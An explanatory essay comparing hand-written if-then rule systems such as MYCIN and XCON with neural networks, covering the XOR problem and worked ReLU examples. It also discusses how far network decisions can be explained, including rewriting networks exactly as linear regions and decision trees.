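# Deep learning in place of hand-written if-then rules, and how far its decisions can be explained

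## Written rules, learned functions and three different claims about explanation

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. For most of the history of computing, a program for deciding something, such as whether to grant a loan, followed instructions that a programmer had written, usually in the form "if this holds, do that". In deep learning, people choose the general shape of a mathematical function, called a neural network, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match a large collection of examples with known answers. Neural networks have replaced written rules in image and speech recognition and in much prediction. Because nobody writes down the grounds for a network's decisions, people have long argued over how far anyone can recover those grounds afterwards.

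The older method uses if-then rules, each of which joins a condition to a conclusion. *Decision Rules*, a textbook chapter, gives the example that if a house is larger than 100 square metres and has a garden, then its value is high. Floor area and the presence of a garden are features, which are measurable properties of the input that a decision can depend on. A program that sorts inputs into classes (here high, middling and low value) is a classifier. One rule seldom covers every case, so a classifier needs several, plus a convention for houses that match two rules or none. A common convention is to try the rules in order, apply the first that fits, and use a default if none does. Expert systems, the best-known rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s, used hundreds of such rules.

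Readers find rules easy to follow only when the rules are few and short (the chapter suggests at most three conditions each) and use features the reader understands. Ten thousand rules about the brightness of single pixels would have the same form but explain very little.

We can plot the inputs as points on a graph, with floor area along one axis and garden size along the other. The classifier's decision boundary is the line where its answer changes from "high" to something else. For a rule built from two cutoffs, this line forms a right-angled corner, but other kinds of classifier have boundaries with other shapes.

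### Why a single weighted sum fails on two switches

A program can instead let each feature count for or against a "yes". It multiplies each feature by a number, called its weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. *Perceptrons*, a set of Brown University course notes (Greenwald and Ewing, 2026), describes the early artificial neurons of the 1950s and 1960s, which worked this way. With two features, the boundary between "yes" and "no" is always a straight line.

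Suppose two switches each have the value 1 when on and 0 when off. If each switch has a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 detects that both are on, and a threshold of 0.5 detects that at least one is on. But no combination of one weight per switch and a single threshold can detect that exactly one is on, a condition logicians call exclusive or (XOR).

No choice of weights and threshold computes XOR, and the proof takes four lines. Call the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold t.

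- Both off must give "no", so 0 is less than t, and t is positive.
- The first switch alone must give "yes", so w1 is at least t.
- The second switch alone must give "yes", so w2 is at least t.
- Both on must give "no", so w1 + w2 is less than t.

But the two middle lines make w1 + w2 at least 2t, which is more than t because t is positive, so the last line contradicts the others. As the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* explains, turning on the second switch must raise the output when the first is off and lower it when the first is on, which a single fixed weight cannot do. This is an interaction, meaning an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. The weighted sum that best fits the four cases by least squared error has both weights at zero and outputs 0.5 every time.

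Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made the result widely known in a 1969 book. *The XOR Problem*, a chapter from another university course, links the result to a slump in funding and interest that lasted until about 1986. Greenwald and Ewing treat it as only one of several factors in roughly a decade of stagnation. They add that researchers already knew that an intermediate layer of units would solve the problem, but lacked a good way to train one.

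### A network that succeeds

A unit in a modern network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple fixed function. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero if the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Income tax with a tax-free allowance follows the same pattern, staying at zero up to the allowance and then rising steadily. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The number of layers is the network's depth, which is the source of the "deep" in deep learning, as the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* notes. All the layers before the last are called hidden layers.

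Two hidden units are enough for XOR:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All four outputs are correct. The unit h1 counts the switches that are on. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both are on, and the output layer then subtracts it twice, which cancels the count. The network needs the ReLU in h2. Without it, the formula reduces to 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 instead of 0 when both switches are off. That formula is just another weighted sum, and stacking more layers of weighted sums would still produce only a weighted sum. With the ReLU, the output has a kink where x1 + x2 passes 1, and the network is a single linear formula on each side of it.

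The weights in the textbook example were set by hand, but in practice people use gradient descent. It starts from small random weights, measures the error on the training examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the measurement and adjustment, often millions of times. If the output weight on h2 were −1 instead of −2, then with both switches on, y would be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the correct 0, giving a squared error of 1. The slope of that error with respect to this weight is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, so a step of one tenth of the slope moves the weight to −1.2. The output falls to 0.8 and the squared error to 0.64. Real training adjusts all the weights at once, over many examples.

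The examples specify what the last layer should produce, but not what h1 or h2 should stand for, and different hidden units can give the same outputs. ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) also computes XOR, with hidden units that mean "only the first is on" and "only the second is on". Changing the weights going into h1 from 1 to 2.5 and the weight coming out of it from 1 to 0.4 also leaves every output unchanged. *Deep Feedforward Networks* notes that gradient descent would usually not arrive at clean whole numbers like those in the worked example. Someone who opened a trained XOR network would more likely find untidy decimals and have to work out that they amount to a count and a correction.

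### If-then rules are non-linear too

One often reads that networks resist understanding because they are non-linear. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) has a version of this: the functions between layers are non-linear, and complex to the point that no human can really interpret them. Complexity may well have that effect. Non-linearity by itself does not, and the plainest evidence is the if-then rule. XOR takes two of them and a default:

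- If the first switch is on and the second is off, answer yes.
- If the first is off and the second is on, answer yes.
- Otherwise answer no.

Anyone can understand an if-then rule without help, even though it is as non-linear as a neural network, because its output jumps when a feature crosses a cutoff. In *Decision trees*, Molnar recommends trees of nested cutoffs for cases where linear models fail because effects are non-linear or features interact. Rules have difficulty with linear relationships. In *Decision Rules*, an algorithm tries to predict a day's bicycle rentals from the number two days earlier, a roughly linear relationship, and has to approximate the slope with a series of intervals.

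The important difference between written rules and networks is where their conditions come from and whether those conditions have names. A person chose floor area and the garden for the house rule because people already think about houses in those terms. In the example network, "h2 is above zero" is also a condition, and it has a name, "both are on", because the network is tiny. A network for photographs has an enormous number of hidden units that combine pixel values in ways learned during training. Nobody chose those combinations, and most of them have no name.

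Algorithms can also learn if-then rules from data, so a decision procedure can come out of training and still be readable. *Decision Rules* runs one such algorithm, RIPPER, on measurements of penguins. The first rule it produces classes a bird as female if its body mass is at most 3,700 grams and its bill depth is at most 18.5 millimetres. The algorithm set those cutoffs from the data, but anyone can read the rules because biologists chose the features and the list is short.

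### Three claims that people run together

When someone says that a network's decisions cannot be explained, they may mean that the rule was too hard for people to write (the writing claim), that the trained network is hard to read (the reading claim), or that no description of its decision exists that is short enough for a human to take in (the existence claim). One of these claims can be true when another is false.

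If a network with a thousand hidden units were trained on the two switches, its weights would be hard to interpret, so the reading claim would hold for it. Yet a person could easily have written the rule by hand, and "exactly one is on" describes all four of its answers completely. In a table of a million coin tosses, by contrast, anyone can look up any row, but there is no shorter description of the whole table. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes the general point that any explanation much simpler than a random function must have substantial error.

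The evidence for the writing claim comes from past attempts to write the rules, or at least to design the features. According to *Deep Feedforward Networks*, designing features by hand was the dominant approach before deep learning, and it took decades of human effort for each task, with little carrying over from speech to vision. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argued in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, somebody would have solved the problem long ago. That is decent evidence that no simple rule was within easy reach. It is weaker evidence that none exists, since people are poor at putting into words what they do without thinking, which Michael Polanyi described as "we know more than we can tell".

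The evidence for the reading claim comes from people who inspect networks and try to follow them, so it depends on who is reading, with what tools, and for how long. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, survey the kinds of opacity that philosophers have distinguished. Paul Humphreys was concerned with computations that have more steps than a person can inspect. Jenna Burrell separated that sort of complexity from two other obstacles, a reader's lack of technical training and an owner's secrecy. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is closed to outsiders because it is proprietary, though its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how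 the network learns.

This may not be permanent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that the patterns AI finds in DNA and protein data are often hard for humans to understand, but that recent research on the inner workings of networks had begun to help. An opaque method can also be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish how far to trust an opaque algorithm without understanding how it works inside, provided that other methods independently check its results.

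Some papers move from the reading claim to a stronger one. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) make a useful distinction between systems that are opaque in practice, because they are too big to go through, and systems that are opaque in principle, which no human is in a position to understand. They classify any system based on neural networks as both. The XOR network is a counterexample, although they set small models aside at the outset. The more serious problem is their reason, which is that training fixes part of the program without a person necessarily overseeing it or knowing which parts came from where. This concerns who wrote the program rather than whether a human can understand it. RIPPER's penguin rules were also produced by training, and nobody would call them opaque in principle. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025)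 similarly moves from the fact that networks extract patterns through layers to the conclusion that the outcome "cannot really be explained".

The existence claim needs different evidence, because failed attempts to find a short description can't show that there isn't one. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online publication AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so it seems unlikely that a paragraph could capture its behaviour. They also cite Hinton's remark about pedestrians and a decade of disappointing efforts to trace what individual units do, treating all three claims as one. Hinton's remark bears on the claim about writing and the disappointing efforts bear on the claim about reading, so only the argument from size bears directly on existence.

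Two theorems also limit how well a model can be explained. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation that humans can interpret, and complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system's behaviour. They would give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts that matter for a given use. Both results are about explaining a system's behaviour as a whole. Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be far simpler than one that covers them all. Neither theorem rules out a short, true explanation of a single decision, such as a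 bank's refusal of a loan.

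## How a hand-written rule system decides and accounts for itself

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could give a short, accurate explanation of a single decision when a doctor asked. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built it at Stanford University to advise on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which drugs to give. The team wrote the knowledge of infectious disease specialists as if-then rules, about 200 in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

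### From the goal back to the evidence

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, sets out a typical rule about bacteria that a laboratory has grown from a patient's sample. It has three conditions. The organism must be Gram-negative (it does not hold a standard purple dye), it must be rod-shaped, and it must be aerobic (it grows in oxygen). If all three hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. In LISP, the programming language of the project, the first condition and the conclusion look like this:

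```
(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)
(CONCLUDE CNTXT CLASS ENTEROBACTERIACEAE TALLY .8)
```

CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is examining, and TALLY for how firmly it has established the conditions. The team built all its rules from about 60 such components and gave each an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence.

MYCIN used backward chaining. It began with a single goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and choose the best. It then looked for whatever it needed to decide whether that rule applied. A program working in the other direction would start from the patient's data and apply every rule that fits.

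1. The goal rule depends on whether any organism requires treatment.
2. Under rule 090, an organism requires treatment if it is associated with significant disease, so the program needs to establish significance.
3. Five rules bear on significance. One of them, rule 038, makes an organism probably significant if it came from a part of the body that is normally sterile, so the program needs the site of the sample.
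4. No rule infers the site, so the program asks the doctor.

For laboratory results, MYCIN asked the doctor first and tried its rules only if the doctor did not know. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried the rules first. If an early condition in a rule failed, the program dropped the rule without asking about its later conditions. Nobody had to lay out the whole chain of rules in advance, because the program kept a list, for each feature, of the rules that could establish it. Adding a new rule's name to that list made it part of the chain.

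### Adding up uncertain evidence

Doctors seldom have certain evidence, so MYCIN stored each conclusion with a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (established). Shortliffe works through the rule above for an organism that is Gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with certainty 0.8 and aerobic with certainty 0.6. The program takes the lowest of the three as its belief in the conditions, then multiplies by the rule's own factor:

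0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Suppose that a second rule supports the same family with a strength of 0.5. If X is the belief so far and Y is the new support, MYCIN combines them as X + Y(1 − X):

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

The second rule closes half of the remaining gap to certainty. Taking the two rules in the opposite order also gives 0.74, and no amount of positive evidence can raise the total above 1. The program treats a condition as false if its certainty is 0.2 or less, so had the certainty for "aerobic" been that low, the first rule would have added nothing. The team chose 0.2 by trial.

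Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it is harder to say what 0.74 means. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reports that the factors in many rules mixed the probability of a cause with the danger of overlooking it. *E. coli* might get a higher number partly because a doctor ought to treat for it just in case. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas that combined them. The formula also counts a finding twice when two rules rest on it, because it has no way to detect the overlap.

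### WHY and HOW

Whenever MYCIN asked the doctor a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The program answered WHY by printing rule 037, split into the part already settled and the part still open. It had established that the organism was a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

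In response to a second WHY, the program moved one step up the chain and printed rule 003, which uses the organism's family to work out its exact identity. HOW moved down the chain. When the doctor asked how the program had established the organism's response to oxygen, it cited rule 027 and the certainty factors that rule had produced. When the doctor asked how it had established the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

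During a consultation, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals and recorded under each one the rules it had tried, whether they had succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. It answered WHY and HOW by reading neighbouring parts of this tree. It could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion, by naming the condition that had failed. Because the rules it printed were the same ones that had produced its advice, the grounds it gave could not differ from the ones it had used.

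### How good was the advice?

A clear explanation would be of little use if the advice were bad. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared the program with doctors on meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The comparison covered the stage when treatment has to start before the laboratory has identified the cause.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student. Including the treatment the patients had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer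 program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
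| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings, or 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. The doctors who had treated the patients also never missed a treatable cause, but usually by prescribing several broad drugs at once, while MYCIN was more selective.

The rule system tops the table, but it scored only two ratings out of 80 above the best specialist, on just ten cases, so I would not conclude that it outperformed the specialist.

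The result shows that a few hundred written rules could match specialists within this narrow field. It also shows how little the specialists agreed. In one case, four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN had, and the other four marked that choice unacceptable. The study tested neither the program's performance on a ward nor doctors' willingness to accept its help.

### What a complete trace leaves out

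Clancey next tried to teach medical students with the rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON that was to take them through MYCIN's cases. He assumed that students would understand rules that specialists had written. The students often could not, and neither WHY nor HOW helped much.

One of the rules forbids prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. MYCIN could print that rule as its reason for avoiding the drug, but the program did not contain the reason for the rule. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. A doctor whose young patient has an infection that no other drug will cure needs to know that the rule protects the child's teeth and not the child's life. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar case, in which a rule for choosing a pair of drugs omits the fact that the two work better together.

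The rules also did not record why a condition was included. One rule begins by requiring that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was only there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but a student might infer that alcohol affects adults differently, because nothing in the rule distinguishes such a condition from one included for medical reasons. MYCIN also could not justify the order of its questions. It tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order. It asked about alcoholism before steroids because somebody had entered rule 535 before rule 543.

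Clancey addressed this by tying rules to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. He wrote a program that restated the conditions of 40 meningitis rules as steps in that account. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, it produced the explanation that an alcoholic patient may breathe secretions from the mouth into the lungs and has weakened defences. The reader still had to supply the remaining steps.

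It is hard to say where such an explanation should stop. The explanation of the tetracycline rule can go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, which few doctors need. An explanation can also satisfy people and be wrong. Medical students learned that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacteria because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited that account, but it is still a good way to remember a correct rule. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) later described a justification as a rationale written after the rule, which helps readers interpret and improve the rule. He no longer treated it as proof that the rule is correct.

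### Why the rule bases became hard to extend

The missing reasons were hard to add. When Clancey's team asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were plainly not reciting steps they had used. Polanyi called knowledge that people have but cannot put into words "tacit knowledge". Builders of expert systems ran into it when they tried to extract rules from experts. This step held up everything else, so it became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

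XCON is the best-documented industrial case of turning expert knowledge into rules. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers with so many options that nearly every order was unique. XCON (at first called R1) checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything went in the cabinets. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes building a first version of about 250 rules from two manuals and conversations with an engineer. That version handled simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it contained half of the knowledge it needed.

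He then showed its output to experts. They could spot a mistake and say what should have happened, and each discussion produced several rules that nobody had mentioned before. Five months later the program had about 750 rules. The special situations had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task, and the experts had supplied it only when they saw a wrong answer. In a test on 50 real orders, the expanded program made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix.

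Rules also affect one another. MYCIN's designers wanted each rule to be independent so that they could add or remove it freely, but exceptions soon appeared. One specialist would ask about a certain skin lesion only if he already suspected the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, and finding the lesion would then strengthen his suspicion. A rule for this uses the organism's identity to establish that same identity, so a simple backward chainer would loop forever. The team made the program apply such rules last, but if two of them applied, their order could still change the final certainty.

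In XCON, when several rules fitted a situation, the more specific one could take precedence. A programmer could therefore change what an old rule did without editing it, by adding a narrower one. McDermott found additions straightforward at 750 rules, but they did not stay that way. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, gives 2,500 rules by about 1984 and calls upkeep probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers had needed about a year, and much help from the university, to take the program over. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the total at 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year, or some 60 a week.

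XCON still performed satisfactorily at that size, but it was getting harder to change. Digital had to keep paying trained people to change it, and developed a new rule language to cope. Yen, Juang and MacGregor, in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, trace part of the difficulty to rules whose purpose nobody had specified. Maintenance programmers faced the same problem that Clancey had identified for students.

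GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that wrote comments on thyroid blood tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, led its builders to change how they worked. Its rule set kept growing after it entered routine use, because specialists rejected some of its comments and somebody had to fit each correction in among the existing rules. Paul Compton and colleagues noticed that specialists rarely explained how they had reached a conclusion, and instead argued why it was better than the mistaken one the program had just given.

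The ripple-down rules method keeps the faulty rule and attaches an exception to it. Suppose a rule reports an underactive thyroid whenever a certain hormone is high, and a specialist objects that this patient already takes thyroid tablets. The specialist adds the exception "if the patient takes thyroid tablets, report that the dose may be too low". It applies only to cases that the first rule has caught, and every other case keeps its old answer. The specialist only has to name a feature that separates the new case from the earlier one. The drawback is that the same exception may have to be added in several places.

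### Conditions that nobody can define

All these programs started from descriptions that people had already made. MYCIN's "You said so" referred to a result that somebody had reported in a word after staining the bacteria and looking at them under a microscope. XCON received a list of parts. The rules could be short because people had already done the work of looking and summed up what they saw in words like "rod".

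A program that has to find a face in a photograph receives only numbers, perhaps a million brightness values. If one of its rules begins "if there is an edge of a face here", the programmer has to define an edge of a face in terms of those values. The definition could start with a sharp change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, but wrinkles, hair and shadows also produce such changes, and a pale cheek against a pale wall may produce none. If the person turns their head or the light moves, most of the values change even though the face is the same. Speech is no easier, because the sound of a "d" varies with the speaker and the vowel that follows, and there is usually no silence between words.

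Almost everyone is an expert at recognizing faces, but interviewing them does not help in writing the rules. Polanyi used faces as an example of tacit knowledge, since we can pick out a face we know among a thousand but usually cannot tell how. MYCIN's specialists could name the sign a rule depended on, even if they could not justify the rule. People can name the parts of a face too, but the program would still have to find the nose or jaw, and nobody has names for the patterns of pixels that make them up. The ripple-down method does not help either, because it needs the expert to name a difference, and someone looking at the wrong face may only be able to say that it is the wrong person.

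## How a network decides, written out as rules

A trained network contains exact conditions of the kind that nobody could supply for faces, and anyone who has the weights can write them down. The small XOR network shows how. Let S stand for x1 + x2. Then h1 = ReLU(S), h2 = ReLU(S − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2. The unit h1 is on when S is above 0, and h2 is on when S is above 1. Two units could be on or off in four combinations, but h2 cannot be on while h1 is off, since any number above 1 is also above 0. That leaves three rules:

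- If S is 0 or less, both units are off and y = 0.
- If S is above 0 and at most 1, only h1 is on and y = S.
- If S is above 1, both units are on and y = S − 2(S − 1), which is 2 − S.

These rules give the same output as the network for every pair of inputs. Suppose the output counts as "yes" when y is at least 0.5. As S rises from 0, y reaches 0.5 at S = 0.5, peaks at S = 1, and falls back to 0.5 at S = 1.5, so the output is "yes" when S is from 0.5 to 1.5. On a graph with one switch along each axis, the decision boundary consists of two parallel slanting lines, and the "yes" inputs fill the strip between them.

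The rules also cover inputs that nobody planned for. If someone replaces the switches with dimmers and sets both to 0.7, then S is 1.4, y is 0.6 and the answer is yes, although it is unclear whether "exactly one is on" describes those settings.

### From an activation pattern to a rule

The same method works for any network made of weighted sums and ReLUs. Once we fix which units are on, no ReLUs remain in the calculation, so the layers combine into a single weighted sum of the inputs. We call the set of units that are on the activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region.

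*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) works through an example network with two inputs, here called a and b, and two hidden layers of three units each. It considers the pattern in which the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off.

1. The totals in the first layer are a, b and −b. To match the pattern, a and b must both be positive, and then −b is automatically negative.
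2. The first layer therefore outputs a, b and 0.
3. The totals in the second layer are b − a, b and 0. To match the pattern, b must be greater than a.
4. The second layer outputs b − a, b and 0, and the output layer subtracts the second of these from the first, which gives −a.

The finished rule is "if a is above 0 and b is above a, output −a". Each of the six units contributed a condition, but these two imply the others.

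For a network with two hidden layers, the whole calculation fits on one line:

y = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + c1) + c2) + c3

Here x is the list of inputs, the Ws are the tables of weights and the cs are the added constants. D1 and D2 hold the activation pattern, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With the pattern fixed, everything except x is a known number, and multiplying out leaves one weight per input and one constant. Stopping the multiplication at a hidden unit gives that unit's total, and so the inequality it contributes. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) gives the general formula for any number of layers and extends it to convolutional networks, a common type for images. Networks that also multiply the outputs of two layers together still break into pieces, but the formula on each piece contains products of inputs as well as a weighted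 sum.

Researchers count regions in different ways. The network with inputs a and b has 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur, and those seven give only three different formulas. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of a linear region in the literature, and those definitions give counts of 3, 4, 5 or 7 for this network. The differences seldom matter for large networks, where most patterns have their own formula, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

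### Every such network is also a tree

A decision tree arranges rules so that they share their early conditions. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, such as floor area, so its boundaries run parallel to the axes of the graph. A tree that tests weighted sums of several features can have slanted boundaries. Villani and McBurney prove that every feedforward ReLU network has a slanted tree that gives the same output for every input. Their construction goes through the hidden units layer by layer and turns each into a test of whether it is on. Each leaf holds the linear formula for the pattern of on and off units along its branch. The tree for XOR first tests whether S is above 0 and outputs 0 if not. Otherwise it tests whether S is above 1, and outputs 2 − S if it is and S if it isn't.

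In a deeper network, each unit's weights are fixed, but the test they apply to the inputs depends on which earlier units are on. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) give an example with one unit per layer in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*. The first unit is on when x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0. If the first unit is off, the second is on when −4·x1 + x2 + 4 ≥ 0. If the first unit is on, the second is on when −3·x2 + 8 ≥ 0, which no longer depends on x1.

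A unit can even be on in two separate ranges of its input. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with a single input x. Two units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and a third multiplies these by 4 and 2, adds them and subtracts 3. Its total is 1 when x is −1, −1 when x is 0, and 1 again when x is 1. Describing what this unit detects requires an "or", because it is on when x is below −0.5 or above 0.5.

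The tree is exact, but its size grows exponentially with the number of units. Lee and Jaakkola show that in networks whose output depends only on the activation pattern, M units can represent a tree with 2^M − 1 tests, which is more than a billion for 30 units. The network stores each unit's weights once, while the tree needs a separate test for the unit on every branch that reaches it. Lee and Jaakkola take advantage of this compactness by training networks on data about molecules and treating them as slanted trees. The results were much better than those of other methods for training such trees.

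Converting small networks can be worthwhile too. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks into decision trees for two standard control exercises, getting a car out of a valley and balancing a pole on a cart. Their algorithm drops every branch that no input can reach, such as "h1 off, h2 on" in the XOR network. Checking mathematically how the controllers would behave was up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the network. Software rather than a person read the trees for this check, and the exercises have only a handful of inputs.

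### One rule can be longer than the network

Each input follows only one branch, even in an enormous tree, but that branch can contain more numbers than the whole network and so may not explain a single decision well. Take a network for handwritten digits with 784 pixels as inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units, and ten outputs, one for each digit. A branch has 96 tests and ends in ten output formulas. Each test or formula uses a weighted sum of up to 784 pixel values plus a constant, which comes to about 83,000 numbers for one rule, compared with about 27,600 for the entire network.

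Some of those tests may be redundant, as they were in the example with a and b. But *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that, for almost every setting of the weights, every region has at least as many sides as there are units in the first hidden layer, or as there are inputs if that number is smaller. Each side is a condition the rule needs, so every rule of the digit network has at least 32 conditions, far more than the three that *Decision Rules* recommends.

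Gaines and Bi also prove that a region has, on average, at most twice as many sides as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With two inputs, the average rule therefore needs no more than four conditions, even in a network with a million units, though there may be a great many rules. In experiments, the regions that contained actual data tended to have more sides than the rest, so the rules that matter in practice are probably longer than average.

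Instead of the full branch, a reader might look for a few pixels that are enough to determine the answer. Finding the smallest such set is itself a hard search problem.

### How many rules there are

A network with N units, each on or off, has at most 2^N activation patterns. That is 4,194,304 for 22 units and about 8 × 10^28 for 96. The number that can actually occur is often lower because of geometry. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each unit switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane. Three lines divide the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight patterns that 2^3 allows, and 96 lines divide it into at most 4,657.

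Depth can sharply increase the number of linear regions in specially built networks. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a construction by Matus Telgarsky that produces a zigzag with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units, so 64 units give more than a million teeth. Each layer folds the line of inputs back on itself, and later layers then treat the overlapping parts identically. But when Hanin and Rolnick added slight random noise to the weights, most of the teeth disappeared.

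So the more useful question is how many regions an ordinary network has. Their paper on activation patterns gives a limit for networks with random weights, which is how training starts. With N units and n inputs, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)^n / n! if N is at least n, and 2^N if N is at most n.

T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how closely their constants cluster. The formula does not include the network's depth. To create many regions, a unit's total has to cross zero many times as the input moves along a line, switching the unit on and off. That takes either very steep slopes or finely coordinated weights. Random weights rarely produce these, and gradient descent does not seem to find them easily. A typical unit adds about one crossing, so a line passes through roughly N regions and a plane contains roughly N²/2.

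Hanin and Rolnick tested this with networks of three hidden layers of 32 units each. Some networks learned to recognize handwritten digits, and the researchers counted the regions along lines from an all-zero image through a training image. Others had two inputs and had to memorize random yes-or-no labels for random points.

| Where they counted | Upper limit for these layers | Predicted | Found in training |
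|---|---|---|---|
| Along a line | 35,937 | 96 | Close to 96 |
| Across a plane | About 148 million | 4,608 | Within a small multiple of 4,608 |

Scrambling some of the digit labels, which forced the network to memorize individual images, raised the number of regions only slightly. In the experiment with random points, the number of regions rose further as the number of points grew, until the task became too hard and training failed.

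Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, found a different pattern in small networks with few inputs. Giving a network more randomly labelled points to learn could sharply reduce the number of regions, and in the hardest cases the network also failed to form a useful decision boundary. Judging a task's difficulty by the number of regions is therefore risky. Neither group found that training brought the number of regions close to the theoretical maximum.

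"Surprisingly few" needs qualifying. The measurements come from lines and planes, while a digit image has 784 pixels. For a network with 96 units and 784 inputs, N is smaller than n, so the formula gives only the old limit of 2^96. For 10,000 units and the same images, with T set to 1, it gives a number about 1,200 digits long instead of about 3,000. The result is good evidence that ordinary networks compute much simpler functions than they could, but listing their rules is still infeasible.

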